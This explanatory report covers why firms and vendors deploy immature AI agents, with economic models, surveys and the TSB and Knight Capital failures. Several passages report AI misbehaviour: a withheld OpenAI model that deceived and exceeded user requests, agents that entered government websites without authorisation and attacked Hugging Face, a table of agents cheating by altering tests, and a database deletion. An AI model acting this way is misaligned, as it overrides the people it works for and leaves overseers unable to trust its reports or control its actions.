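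The firms that received the figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the others. When a firm's estimate of the share of domestic rivals that would invest rose by one percentage point, its own planned share rose by 0.57 points, while changes in its estimate for foreign firms had no clear effect. The response to domestic rivals was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were partly afraid of falling behind and not only learning from others.

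Firms raised their plans based on figures that contained no information about whether their rivals' investments had worked. This kind of evidence drives cascades, in which firms copy one another's decisions instead of relying on their own information.

However, in a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms earlier that year, *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) found that learning about rivals' use of advanced technology had no significant effect on firms' plans to use AI. The same information made firms 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots. The experiment could have missed a modest effect on AI plans. The researchers also suggest that many firms already planned to use AI, and that firms may be more cautious about copying a technology that their peers are still trying out.

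Firms in the Italian study reported whether they would use AI, while firms in the European study reported how much of their investment would go to it. News about rivals may lead firms that already use AI to spend more without leading others to start. Both experiments recorded plans instead of actual spending, and neither covered agents specifically or how much testing firms would do.

Both studies also found that firms underestimated how many of their rivals had adopted AI, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic rivals in the European study. This is the opposite of what one would expect if hype were making managers think everyone else was ahead. Managers may worry more about a few conspicuous competitors than about the overall number of adopters.

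### Boards and chief executives

In interviews reported in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), managers described feeling stressed when competitors publicly showed working uses of AI and their own firm did not even have a prototype. Some said that advisers and investors told them about whatever other companies were doing, so their firms felt pushed into AI rather than looking for good uses themselves.

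Surveys suggest that boards push harder for AI than chief executives would like. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* reports on a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Among the chief executives, 61% said their boards were rushing AI, and about a third said their board overestimated how many human abilities AI could replace. The chief executives thought that returns from AI determined 35% of their performance evaluation, while board members put the figure at 27%.

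A chief executive who is behind schedule has an obvious reason to call the board impatient, so the 61% figure doesn't establish that boards are wrong. The difference in how executives and boards see the evaluation may be more informative, because executives respond to the pressure they think they are under, even if the board intends less. In data from the same consultancy, published in the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), half of chief executives believed their job stability depended on integrating AI successfully that year.

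Executives in that position may prefer being wrong along with their competitors to being wrong alone. A chief executive whose agent fails when every competitor's does can blame the technology, but one who waited while competitors succeeded cannot. This makes early deployment attractive to the executive even when waiting would be better for the firm on average.

Surveys by two companies that sell help with technology projects found similar pressure. In IBM's survey, 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood them, though the question was not limited to AI. In a Logicalis survey, 51% of chief information officers thought their organisation was implementing AI too fast, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

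None of these studies compares a firm's planned launch date with the actual one after a rival's announcement or a board's intervention. That comparison, along with a record of which tests the firm dropped, would provide much better evidence that pressure from others leads firms to deploy immature agents. There is fairly good evidence that rivals influence firms' plans to spend on AI and that executives feel hurried. It is reasonable to infer that this pressure shortens testing.

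### Why rivals can be a reason to wait

A firm can lose customers to rivals if its agent fails, just as it can if it waits. In the example of the two shops, suppose an early agent has a 25% chance of failing so visibly that customers worth $700,000 leave for the other shop. Otherwise, it wins customers worth $700,000 as before. Deploying first then brings in customers worth $350,000 on average ($0.75 \times 700{,}000 - 0.25 \times 700{,}000$). That is below the $500,000 at which rushing pays, so both shops wait. Even a 15% chance of failure would be enough to make them wait.

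Competition deters agent failures only if customers notice them, and customers seldom notice that a refund was wrongly refused. It therefore discourages dramatic failures, such as Replit's agent deleting a database, much more than quiet ones. It is also a weak deterrent if every shop has deployed a similar agent, because dissatisfied customers then can't get better service by switching.

Besides keeping the decision open, late adopters get a better and often cheaper agent. They can learn which vendors' products failed, if early adopters talk about it, and hire people who have already made the mistakes. In the shops' case, the advantage is worth $500,000, the difference between a loss of $200,000 today and a gain of $300,000 in two years. A firm that deploys early is certain to give up that advantage, but any customers it wins may return to the rival once the rival has its own agent.

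## Why developers and vendors release agents early

A firm that doesn't build its own agents can deploy an immature one only if a vendor has released it. Vendors can repair software after they sell it, and a repair costs them about the same however many customers receive it. Customers also pay for most of the accidents, so a vendor or developer that makes its agent safer gets only part of the benefit. These are reasons to release early, but a developer can also lose a great deal from a bad release. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model shortly before its planned launch.

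### Selling first and repairing later

A software vendor can write a patch once and send it to every customer for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker has to repair faulty cars one at a time. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a vendor choosing when to release a product and how much to spend on patching it later. They showed that a larger market gives the vendor reason to release earlier, with more faults, and patch afterwards.

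Suppose a vendor can release an agent now or test it for three more months. Each customer would pay $1,000 for those three months, but faults would cost the vendor $600 per customer in refunds and lost goodwill before it fixed them. Early release nets $400 per customer, but fixing the faults after release costs $200,000 more than fixing them during testing, whatever the number of customers. By releasing early, the vendor would lose $160,000 with 100 customers, break even with 500, and gain $1.8 million with 5,000.

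If the product were a machine that cost $500 per customer to repair, early release would lose $100 on every sale, so it would be a mistake in a market of any size. Arora and colleagues draw the same contrast with physical goods, where market size does not affect the choice of quality.

Early release can also benefit customers. In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer faults, than is best for society. This seems to follow from the effect of market size, because a monopolist keeps its price high, sells to fewer customers and so gains less from releasing early. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in an earlier working paper with the same title, added a competitor. The vendor whose product customers valued more then released it earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more faults at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support.

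Vendors usually run agents on their own or rented servers, so they bear more of the cost of defects than if customers ran the software. This would make them more careful if nothing else changed, but hosting changes the rest of the business too. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) presents a model in which a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them. The hosting vendor also earns more, which may partly explain this.

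### Customers as testers

Early release also gives a vendor free testers. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) describes how automatic crash reports reveal faults that a vendor's own staff can't reproduce because the cause lies in the customer's equipment or data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010.

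In their model, a product starts with $B$ faults, of which people have found $D$ by time $t$. The rate of discovery is

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \omega(t)\,(B - D)$$

Before release, $\omega$ depends on the vendor's own testing. After release, it grows with the number of customers who report faults. Suppose a vendor's testers find the remaining faults at a continuous rate of 10% per month, while 1,000 customers together find them at 50% per month. In three months, the testers would find about 26% of the faults and the customers about 78%.

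A vendor loses goodwill when customers encounter faults, and it loses goodwill faster as the number of faults or customers grows. A fault does little damage if customers report it while there are few of them, which is an argument for releasing to a small group first. August and Niculescu also found that a vendor should sometimes release later when customers report more errors, perhaps because the vendor then needs less time on the market to find the same number of faults.

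Customers are much worse at testing agents than conventional software. A crash is obvious, but a refund sent to the wrong person may look like a completed task. Most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues studied looked successful. If customers noticed only a fifth of the faults they met, the rate at which they find faults in the example would drop to 10% a month, no better than the vendor's own testers. The vendor would then learn nothing extra from releasing early, while its customers would have to deal with the errors.

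### Damage that a patch cannot undo

A patch can stop an error from happening again, but it doesn't undo the damage already done. A program crash may lose an hour's work, but an agent can send money to a stranger or delete records within seconds, as in the database deletion of April 2026.

Suppose the agent in the first example also causes an average of $2,000 in irreversible damage per customer during the three months. If the vendor's contracts cap its liability so that it pays only $100 of that damage, early release still brings in $300 per customer. With 5,000 customers, the vendor gains $1.3 million and the customers bear $9.5 million of damage. If the vendor had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $1,600 per customer, and a larger market would make early release less attractive. The effect of market size that Arora and colleagues found therefore depends on damage being repairable,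 or on someone else paying for it.

Agents can also be harder to repair. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes* distinguishes a deep fix, which corrects the root cause of a fault, from a shallow one, which only suppresses the symptom, so that related faults soon appear. For example, if an agent wrongly refunds a gift card because it misreads refund policies in general, the vendor can stop that mistake by telling it never to refund gift cards, but the agent will make others. The root cause may lie in another company's model, which the vendor can't retrain.

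Releasing a product early and fixing it later suits agents better than older software in one respect, because a vendor that hosts its agent can update it for every customer at once, or switch it off. With older software, many people never install patches. The WannaCry attack struck over 200,000 computers in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used.

### Who pays for safety when firms share a model

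When a developer supplies a model to many firms, each side can leave safety work to the other. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. The firms might be travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancellation. When accidents happen, the firms face penalties and lose reputation, but the provider loses nothing directly.

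The parties act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting more training data.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, which sets their prices and profits.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces, including accidents but not the fee, is

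$$a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $k$ is the firm's own safety investment and $n$ is the provider's. The number $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a firm's work less well than the firm's own data. The cost of accidents that more training could prevent is proportional to $b$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly training reduces it. Gordon and Loeb used the same mathematical form for computer security.

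Each firm aims for a total level of safety, $k + n^{\rho}$, and supplies whatever the provider has not. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the firm but not the industry, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and $\beta = 1$, Tsoy's formulas imply about 1.9 times the level of safety that would be most profitable for the industry.

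That doesn't mean the products are too safe. Industry profit leaves out consumers, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts what they gain from the products but not the harm they suffer in accidents. Firms also choose less safety when they pay for less of that harm. In the same example, firms that paid for only a quarter of it would choose half the level of safety. Competition pushes firms above the level of safety that would maximize industry profit, but more competition can still lower the level they choose. Going from two firms to five would reduce it by about 20%, because each firm would sell less and so gain less from lower costs.

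The provider benefits from safety only through the fees firms pay for access. It has already spent the money on safety when bargaining begins, so the firms don't need to compensate it for that cost, and the two sides divide only the gain from access. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save five firms $300,000 each. The industry would be $500,000 better off, but a provider that could collect only half of the savings would receive $750,000 and lose money. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for the training, but they can't do so because each negotiates separately.

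This shortfall can be large. With equal bargaining power between the two sides, flat subscriptions and $\rho = 0.5$, the provider invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit. If the five firms in the example instead pay by the token (the unit of text a model processes), the provider invests about an eighth, because fees per token discourage use and leave less gain to divide.

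These two figures apply only when the firms still do some safety training of their own. In that case, the firms make up the whole safety shortfall, so the finished product is as safe as it would otherwise have been, but making it safe costs more. Real customers may not make up the shortfall. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, so they could hardly have known how large it was.

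Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that no firm drives another out of the market and that accidents are ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. The main model has a single provider, which can't lose customers to a safer competitor. It also has no launch date, so it can explain why a provider would spend too little on safety before release, but not why it would choose one release date over another. Tsoy reports similar results in an extension where the provider is liable for accidents. In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, although a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

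### Races between developers

Developers of the most capable models also worry about falling behind each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed $g$, measured as a share of the firms' maximum speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

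A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the risk of disaster if both firms race from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Both firms race |
| Between the two limits | Both race, or both keep to the pace of safety |
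| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both keep to the pace of safety |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more by slowing down together, but neither can achieve this alone. In one example, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up would earn about 1.5% less than by racing, because the rival would keep racing. If $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

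Little of this applies to a refund agent. The firms in the model hold back because a disaster would ruin them both, whereas a vendor whose refund agent fails may just lose customers to its rival. Each vendor therefore has its own reason to be careful, which the model leaves out. The model would be more relevant if one vendor's accident turned customers or regulators against agents in general. The model also concerns how fast firms develop AI, and a firm can develop AI quickly while releasing products slowly.

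*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) likewise leaves the value of serving customers out of developers' payoffs. In its illustrative scenario, three competing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, and most of the extra risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

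Some developers tie their safety rules to what rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI was releasing models quickly in September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, about two weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

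On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when blocked is more useful to a customer, but also more likely to find a way around a restriction.

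The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day, and a developer that always put the launch first would have gone ahead. But delaying also made commercial sense. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so OpenAI gave up just the extra revenue from an improved version. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A bad release would also have harmed OpenAI more than usual at that moment. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another accident might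 have brought regulation or lost OpenAI large customers. The case shows that a developer will hold back an agent when a failure would harm the developer itself, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The withheld model makes this claim more credible, though a company under political pressure would want to make it.

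### Tests cut short for a launch

There is less evidence of developers rushing releases than one might expect. In the clearest reported case, the Washington Post wrote in 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to hurry through tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, twelve former employees argued in a court brief that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

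Neither case concerns an agent's reliability. People mostly used GPT-4o through a chatbot, and the hurried tests were for catastrophic risks. The court brief was about future incentives. Similar cases may well exist among agent vendors, but to identify them, outsiders would need to know both the test plan and what the vendor did. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management by AI companies is still voluntary, so a vendor that shortens its tests may break no rule and have nothing to report.

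### Whether buyers can see the difference

A vendor has more reason to test its agent when customers will pay more for a tested one. Suppose extra testing costs a vendor $0.40 per task and makes its agent worth $1 more per task to a customer. If customers can see the improvement, the vendor can raise its price by more than $0.40. If they can't, they will pay no more than they would for a rival's untested agent, and the vendor earns $0.40 less per task.

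Agents can differ greatly. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. Cheating can include altering a test so that faulty code passes.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
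| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google makes both the third and the last model in the table, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often its agents cheat.

A buyer able to recognise cheating could find the worst of these models without help, because Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly cheat many times in 25 trial runs like Gray Swan's. But Claude Fable 5.2 would have a 35% chance of not cheating at all in those runs ($0.959^{25}$), and GPT-6.2 Astra would have an 82% chance, so the buyer could easily fail to tell those two apart.

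The smaller difference could still be worth paying for. The better model would be worth $2.31 more per task to a firm that bore the whole loss, and $0.83 more to a firm that bore a quarter of it. Both figures are based on the values from the earlier example of human review and on the assumption that the two models would cheat as often in a firm's work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, without anyone noticing. When customers pay for little of the damage, vendors have less reason to prevent it, even if customers can see exactly how agents differ.

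The rates in everyday work are probably different, because vendors add their own tools, instructions and checks to the model. Developers may also learn to do well on a public test without improving much elsewhere, particularly if their models can detect tests. Even so, a published comparison gives developers a reason to compete on something buyers could not see before.

Older software offers some evidence that such comparisons matter. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors' products and found that the time a vendor took to patch a flaw depended on the other vendors affected, including those in different markets. One plausible reason is that customers can see when a vendor is slower than others to fix the same flaw.

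A vendor could also show that its agent is reliable by offering to pay for its mistakes. If each mistake does $60 of damage, full compensation would cost an average of $0.60 per task for an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, and $6 for one that errs in 10%. Only the vendor of the better agent could afford the offer at an ordinary price, so the offer would give buyers evidence that the agent is reliable without their having to test it. Contracts that cap the vendor's liability remove this signal, because a vendor with a poor agent can offer the same terms.

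## Sunk costs and the decision to roll back

A firm whose agent fails too often can repair it, give it easier work, or roll it back by withdrawing it or returning to the earlier process. Managers often resist rollback because of what they have already spent. But rollback can itself be expensive, especially if the people who used to do the work have left, in which case keeping a bad agent for a while may be cheaper.

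### Money that is already gone

A decision should depend only on the costs and benefits it can still change. Suppose a firm has spent $1.2 million on an agent and needs another $200,000 to get it working. The $1.2 million is gone whether or not the firm finishes, so the firm should compare only the $200,000 with what the finished agent would bring in. If the agent would bring in $150,000, the firm should stop, because finishing would lose another $50,000. If it would bring in $300,000, the firm should finish, even though the whole project will lose $1.1 million.

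People often let sunk costs influence their decisions. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive who funds research in one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. After hearing how the division had done, they decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups, who had seen good results or had not made the choice, gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million.

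This result has not held up well. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) cites two earlier studies that also found no such effect under very similar conditions. The idea that personal responsibility drives the extra spending is therefore less certain than the experiment's fame suggests.

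*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested the effect of past spending more directly. A theatre sold season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, chosen at random. Over the first five plays, customers who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, and those in the two discount groups used 3.3. All of them already had their tickets, so the price should no longer have mattered. The difference was barely statistically significant, with fewer than 20 people in each group, and it disappeared in the second half of the season.

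In another of their experiments, closer to a business decision, students imagined running an airline whose $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar was 90% complete. A competitor then began selling a plane that was faster, cheaper to run and also invisible to radar. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. When an employee instead proposed spending $1 million to start building such a plane, only 10 of 60 students agreed.

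The two versions differ in more than past spending, because in the first the last $1 million completes a $10 million plane. Arkes and Blumer also tried a new $10 million project, which again only 10 of 60 students supported, but that project needed ten times as much new money. Some students may reasonably have thought that a whole plane for another $1 million was a better offer, though it is hard to see who would have bought it with a superior rival already on sale.

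Students also gave the nearly finished plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for the new project. Past spending on an agent may therefore inflate the forecast a firm gets from that agent's manager.

### Evidence from company takeovers

Guenzel, in *In Too Deep*, measured the effect of sunk costs on real firms. In some takeovers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, so if the stock market rises before the deal closes, it pays more in dollars for the same business. Guenzel tested whether buyers that paid more for this reason were slower to sell the business later.

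Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these price changes made firms 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business. If 10% of firms would otherwise have sold in a given year, about 9.1% would do so after the price increase. The effect fell by 30% to 50% after the chief executive who made the deal left. Market movements after the deal closed did not predict sales, which suggests that the price itself mattered, not general market conditions.

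An effect of this size would seldom decide whether a firm keeps a failing agent. Buying a company is also a larger and more public commitment than deploying an agent. But these executives had far more experience and more at stake than students, and sunk costs still influenced them.

### Why software projects run on

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Past spending is only one possible cause. Managers may also want to justify an earlier choice, or may never hear the bad news because their staff hide it. Keil and colleagues received 579 survey replies from members of a professional association for information systems auditors, whose careers seldom depend on whether a particular project succeeds. The more experienced respondents' estimates of the share of software projects that escalate ranged from 30% to 38% across three questions.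 Escalating projects continued for an average of 21 months after the auditor thought the firm should have stopped or redirected them.

Only 23% of the escalated projects succeeded, compared with 84% of the others. This gap doesn't measure the harm from continuing, because the others had gone so smoothly that nobody questioned them. A fairer comparison would be with troubled projects that managers stopped or changed in time, but the survey did not include them.

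The auditors also described how the main decision-maker behaved. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds that a project had escalated, after allowing for the project's size.

| What the auditor reported | Odds of escalation |
|---|---|
| "We are nearly there" or "we have come too far to quit" | 21 times higher |
| Hiding or distorting bad news | 7.3 times higher |
| Career reasons to avoid reporting failure | 3.7 times higher |
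| Pointing to past spending | 4.2 times higher |
| Fear of looking bad to others | 3.6 times higher |

If a project would otherwise have a 50% chance of escalating, multiplying the odds by 4.2 raises that chance to 81%. The factor of 21 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 8 to 54, and probably too high. People only argue that a project is nearly finished when someone has suggested stopping it, which had not happened in the smooth projects. The auditors were also judging other people's motives in hindsight.

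Even so, the sense of being nearly finished is particularly dangerous with agents. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right looks almost ready, but the remaining work may be much greater than the work already done. To reach 99.9%, its failure rate must fall tenfold twice, and Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut to be as hard as the one before.

### Good reasons to continue

Continuing with a troubled project is not always a mistake. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to consider past spending because of the information it carries, its effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. For example, a firm that has spent most of its budget on one agent may be able to afford to finish it but not to start a better one. A firm known for dropping projects early may struggle to persuade staff to learn the next system.

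Past spending can be informative when people forget why they started a project. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who may not remember the original forecast of a project's value. The investor can infer from a large first investment that the forecast was good, and so has some reason to continue. This argument is weak for a firm that kept its original business case, because the firm can read the forecast there. It is weaker still if the agent's error rate in live use has already proved the forecast wrong.

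A firm may also keep a losing agent running to preserve the option of using a better model later. Suppose an agent loses $50,000 a month, and a new model due in three months has a 30% chance of turning that into a gain of $100,000 a month for the following year. If the firm dismantles the agent now, rebuilding it would cost $800,000. Continuing for three months loses $150,000 and offers a 30% chance of $1.2 million, so it is worth $210,000 on average. Dismantling the agent and rebuilding it only if the model turns out well is worth $120,000 on average. If the chance were only 10%, continuing would lose $30,000 on average and dismantling would be better.

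The firm might do better still by pausing the agent. If people can take over the work at little extra cost and the firm keeps the agent's connections and tests in place, pausing avoids the $150,000 loss and raises the option's value to $360,000. The value of being able to use an agent later therefore doesn't always justify running it now.

### Telling a good reason from an excuse

A good reason to keep using an agent doesn't depend on what the firm has already spent on it. Managers can test their reasons by imagining that another firm offered them the same agent, in its present state, for free. If they would refuse it, and rolling back would cost little, they are keeping the agent only because of past spending.

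Someone who wants to keep an option open should be able to say what would make them give it up. In the example, the firm should drop the agent if the new model disappoints. If the manager then asks to wait for the next model, and the one after that, the firm keeps paying $50,000 a month for an option it never intends to give up.

Reputation is harder to judge because a decision can be good for the manager and bad for the firm. A manager who admits failure may lose a promotion but save the firm a great deal of money. A firm can reduce this conflict by letting someone who didn't start the project decide whether it continues. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organisation and found that it helped under some conditions. Guenzel's results on departing chief executives also suggest that a new decision-maker is less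 attached to old spending, though still influenced by it.

### What it costs to go back

A firm deciding whether to roll back an agent should count the future costs of switching back, which are easy to confuse with sunk costs. The firm may have dismissed the clerks who handled refunds, and would have to hire and train new ones. It may have cancelled the old software. The agent may have changed thousands of records in ways that the old process can't read or that someone has to check first. Customers may have learned to use the new service, or moved to it under new terms.

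Suppose the agent's errors cost the firm $l$ a month, and it brings in $b$ a month more than the old process would, before counting those errors. A repair would take $n$ months, and switching back costs $K$. If the switch is immediate, the firm should roll back when

$$ln > K + bn$$

The left-hand side is the expected future loss from continuing. The right-hand side is the switching cost plus the benefit the firm gives up.

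Suppose a firm's refund agent saves $100,000 a month but makes errors that cost $250,000 a month, so the firm loses $150,000 a month on it. The firm has dismantled its old refund department, and rebuilding it would cost $600,000 and take four months, during which the agent would lose another $600,000. Rolling back would therefore cost $1.2 million, as much as running the faulty agent for eight months. If the vendor could repair the agent in six months, the firm should keep it, even though the old process was better.

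That conclusion assumes the firm pays for all the damage. If customers bear three quarters of the $250,000 in monthly damage, errors cost the firm only $62,500, less than the agent saves. The firm would then have no financial reason to roll back, even if doing so were easy.

### Paying to keep the old process ready

The firm could have kept the old process on standby. It could have paid a few experienced clerks to keep handling a small share of refunds by hand, maintained the old software and saved a daily copy of the records in the old format. If switching back had then cost only $100,000 and taken a few days, it would have paid for itself much sooner.

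| | Old process dismantled | Old process on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of switching back | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Time to switch back | 4 months | A few days |
| Net loss during the switch | $600,000 | Very little |
| Rollback pays if a repair would take more than | 8 months | About 3 weeks |

Suppose the standby costs $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, and would save the firm $1.1 million after a serious failure that took a year to repair. The standby is worth paying for if the chance of such a failure that year is above about 16%. That chance should fall as the agent builds up a good record, and once it drops below about 1.4% a month, the firm can stop paying for the standby.

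A short payback cutoff would often rule out the standby. If the agent cost $1.2 million and worked as planned, it would pay back in 12 months without a standby and in just over 14 with one. The standby costs money every month but saves money only if the agent fails, and the payback calculation is based on the agent working. A manager with a 12-month deadline would have to leave out the standby, even if the agent had a 25% risk of failure and the standby would save $275,000 a year on average.

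Many firms can roll back more cheaply because they only subscribe to AI and can cancel, but cancelling doesn't bring back any staff they have dismissed.

### TSB's move with no way back

An irreversible launch can be very expensive, as it was for the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved about 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of its two regulators. The bank had been renting a stable system from Lloyds, its former owner, and could have continued until 2024.

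When the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, it estimated that moving TSB to Sabadell's technology would save about £160 million a year, and it aimed to finish by the end of 2017. TSB planned backwards from that deadline, an approach its own documents called "right-to-left", and chose 5 November 2017 for the move. TSB later acknowledged that it had set the date with very little information and had used it to make staff and suppliers work quickly.

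TSB missed the date. In September 2017 it publicly promised to move in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The plan included much more testing, but the project soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from parts of the plan to stay on schedule. Some services that had already moved to the new system had failures, which TSB treated as expected problems that would pass as the system matured, much as a manager might dismiss an agent's early losses as the bottom of a J-curve.

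TSB's new system used two data centres working together, so that one could take over if the other failed. In the last weeks before the launch, TSB took a shortcut and agreed to test only one. Its technology staff made the decision informally and did not see it as a risk. As a direct consequence, errors in how the two centres worked together interrupted customers' online and mobile banking after the launch.

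In December 2015, TSB's directors decided to keep the right to a copy of the Lloyds system as a fallback until they knew that the new one worked. They gave up that right on 10 April 2018 by approving formal notice to Lloyds, before they had some of the most important evidence about whether they would need it. The final report on how the new system performed under load arrived on 17 April, and the board met the next day with a 972-page memo to consider.

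The customer data moved successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services began to fail almost at once. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. TSB could not return to the Lloyds system. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online and puts the total cost at £330 million. Tech Monitor's *TSB’s Slaughter and May Report* gives £366 million. The Bank of England reported combined fines of £48.65 million.

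The expected saving was £160 million a year, so each month of delay would have cost about £13 million. Even on the lower estimate, the failure cost as much as a delay of about two years. A few more months of testing would have cost far less, though TSB could not have known this in advance, and a longer wait would not have guaranteed a smooth launch.

It is unclear how far sunk costs were to blame. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Identifying and rescuing seriously troubled projects* (2019), a set of teaching slides, treats commitment to a launch date as a form of escalation, and TSB's behaviour partly fits this. The regulator instead blamed poor planning, testing and supervision of suppliers, and accepted that TSB had always intended to wait until it was ready. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* records that a law firm's independent review concluded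 that TSB was not ready and went live with a system that was "neither stable nor complete".

### How a partial reversal cost Knight Capital more

A rollback can fail if the firm restores the wrong software, as Knight Capital, an American trading firm, learned on 1 August 2012. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains what happened.

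To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to orders, that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, the old function started again.

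The old function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and never tested the function afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

While the orders were going out, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still held the old function, and incoming orders still carried the flag that triggered it, so all seven began doing what the eighth was doing. The earlier software was no longer safe to run with the orders Knight was now receiving.

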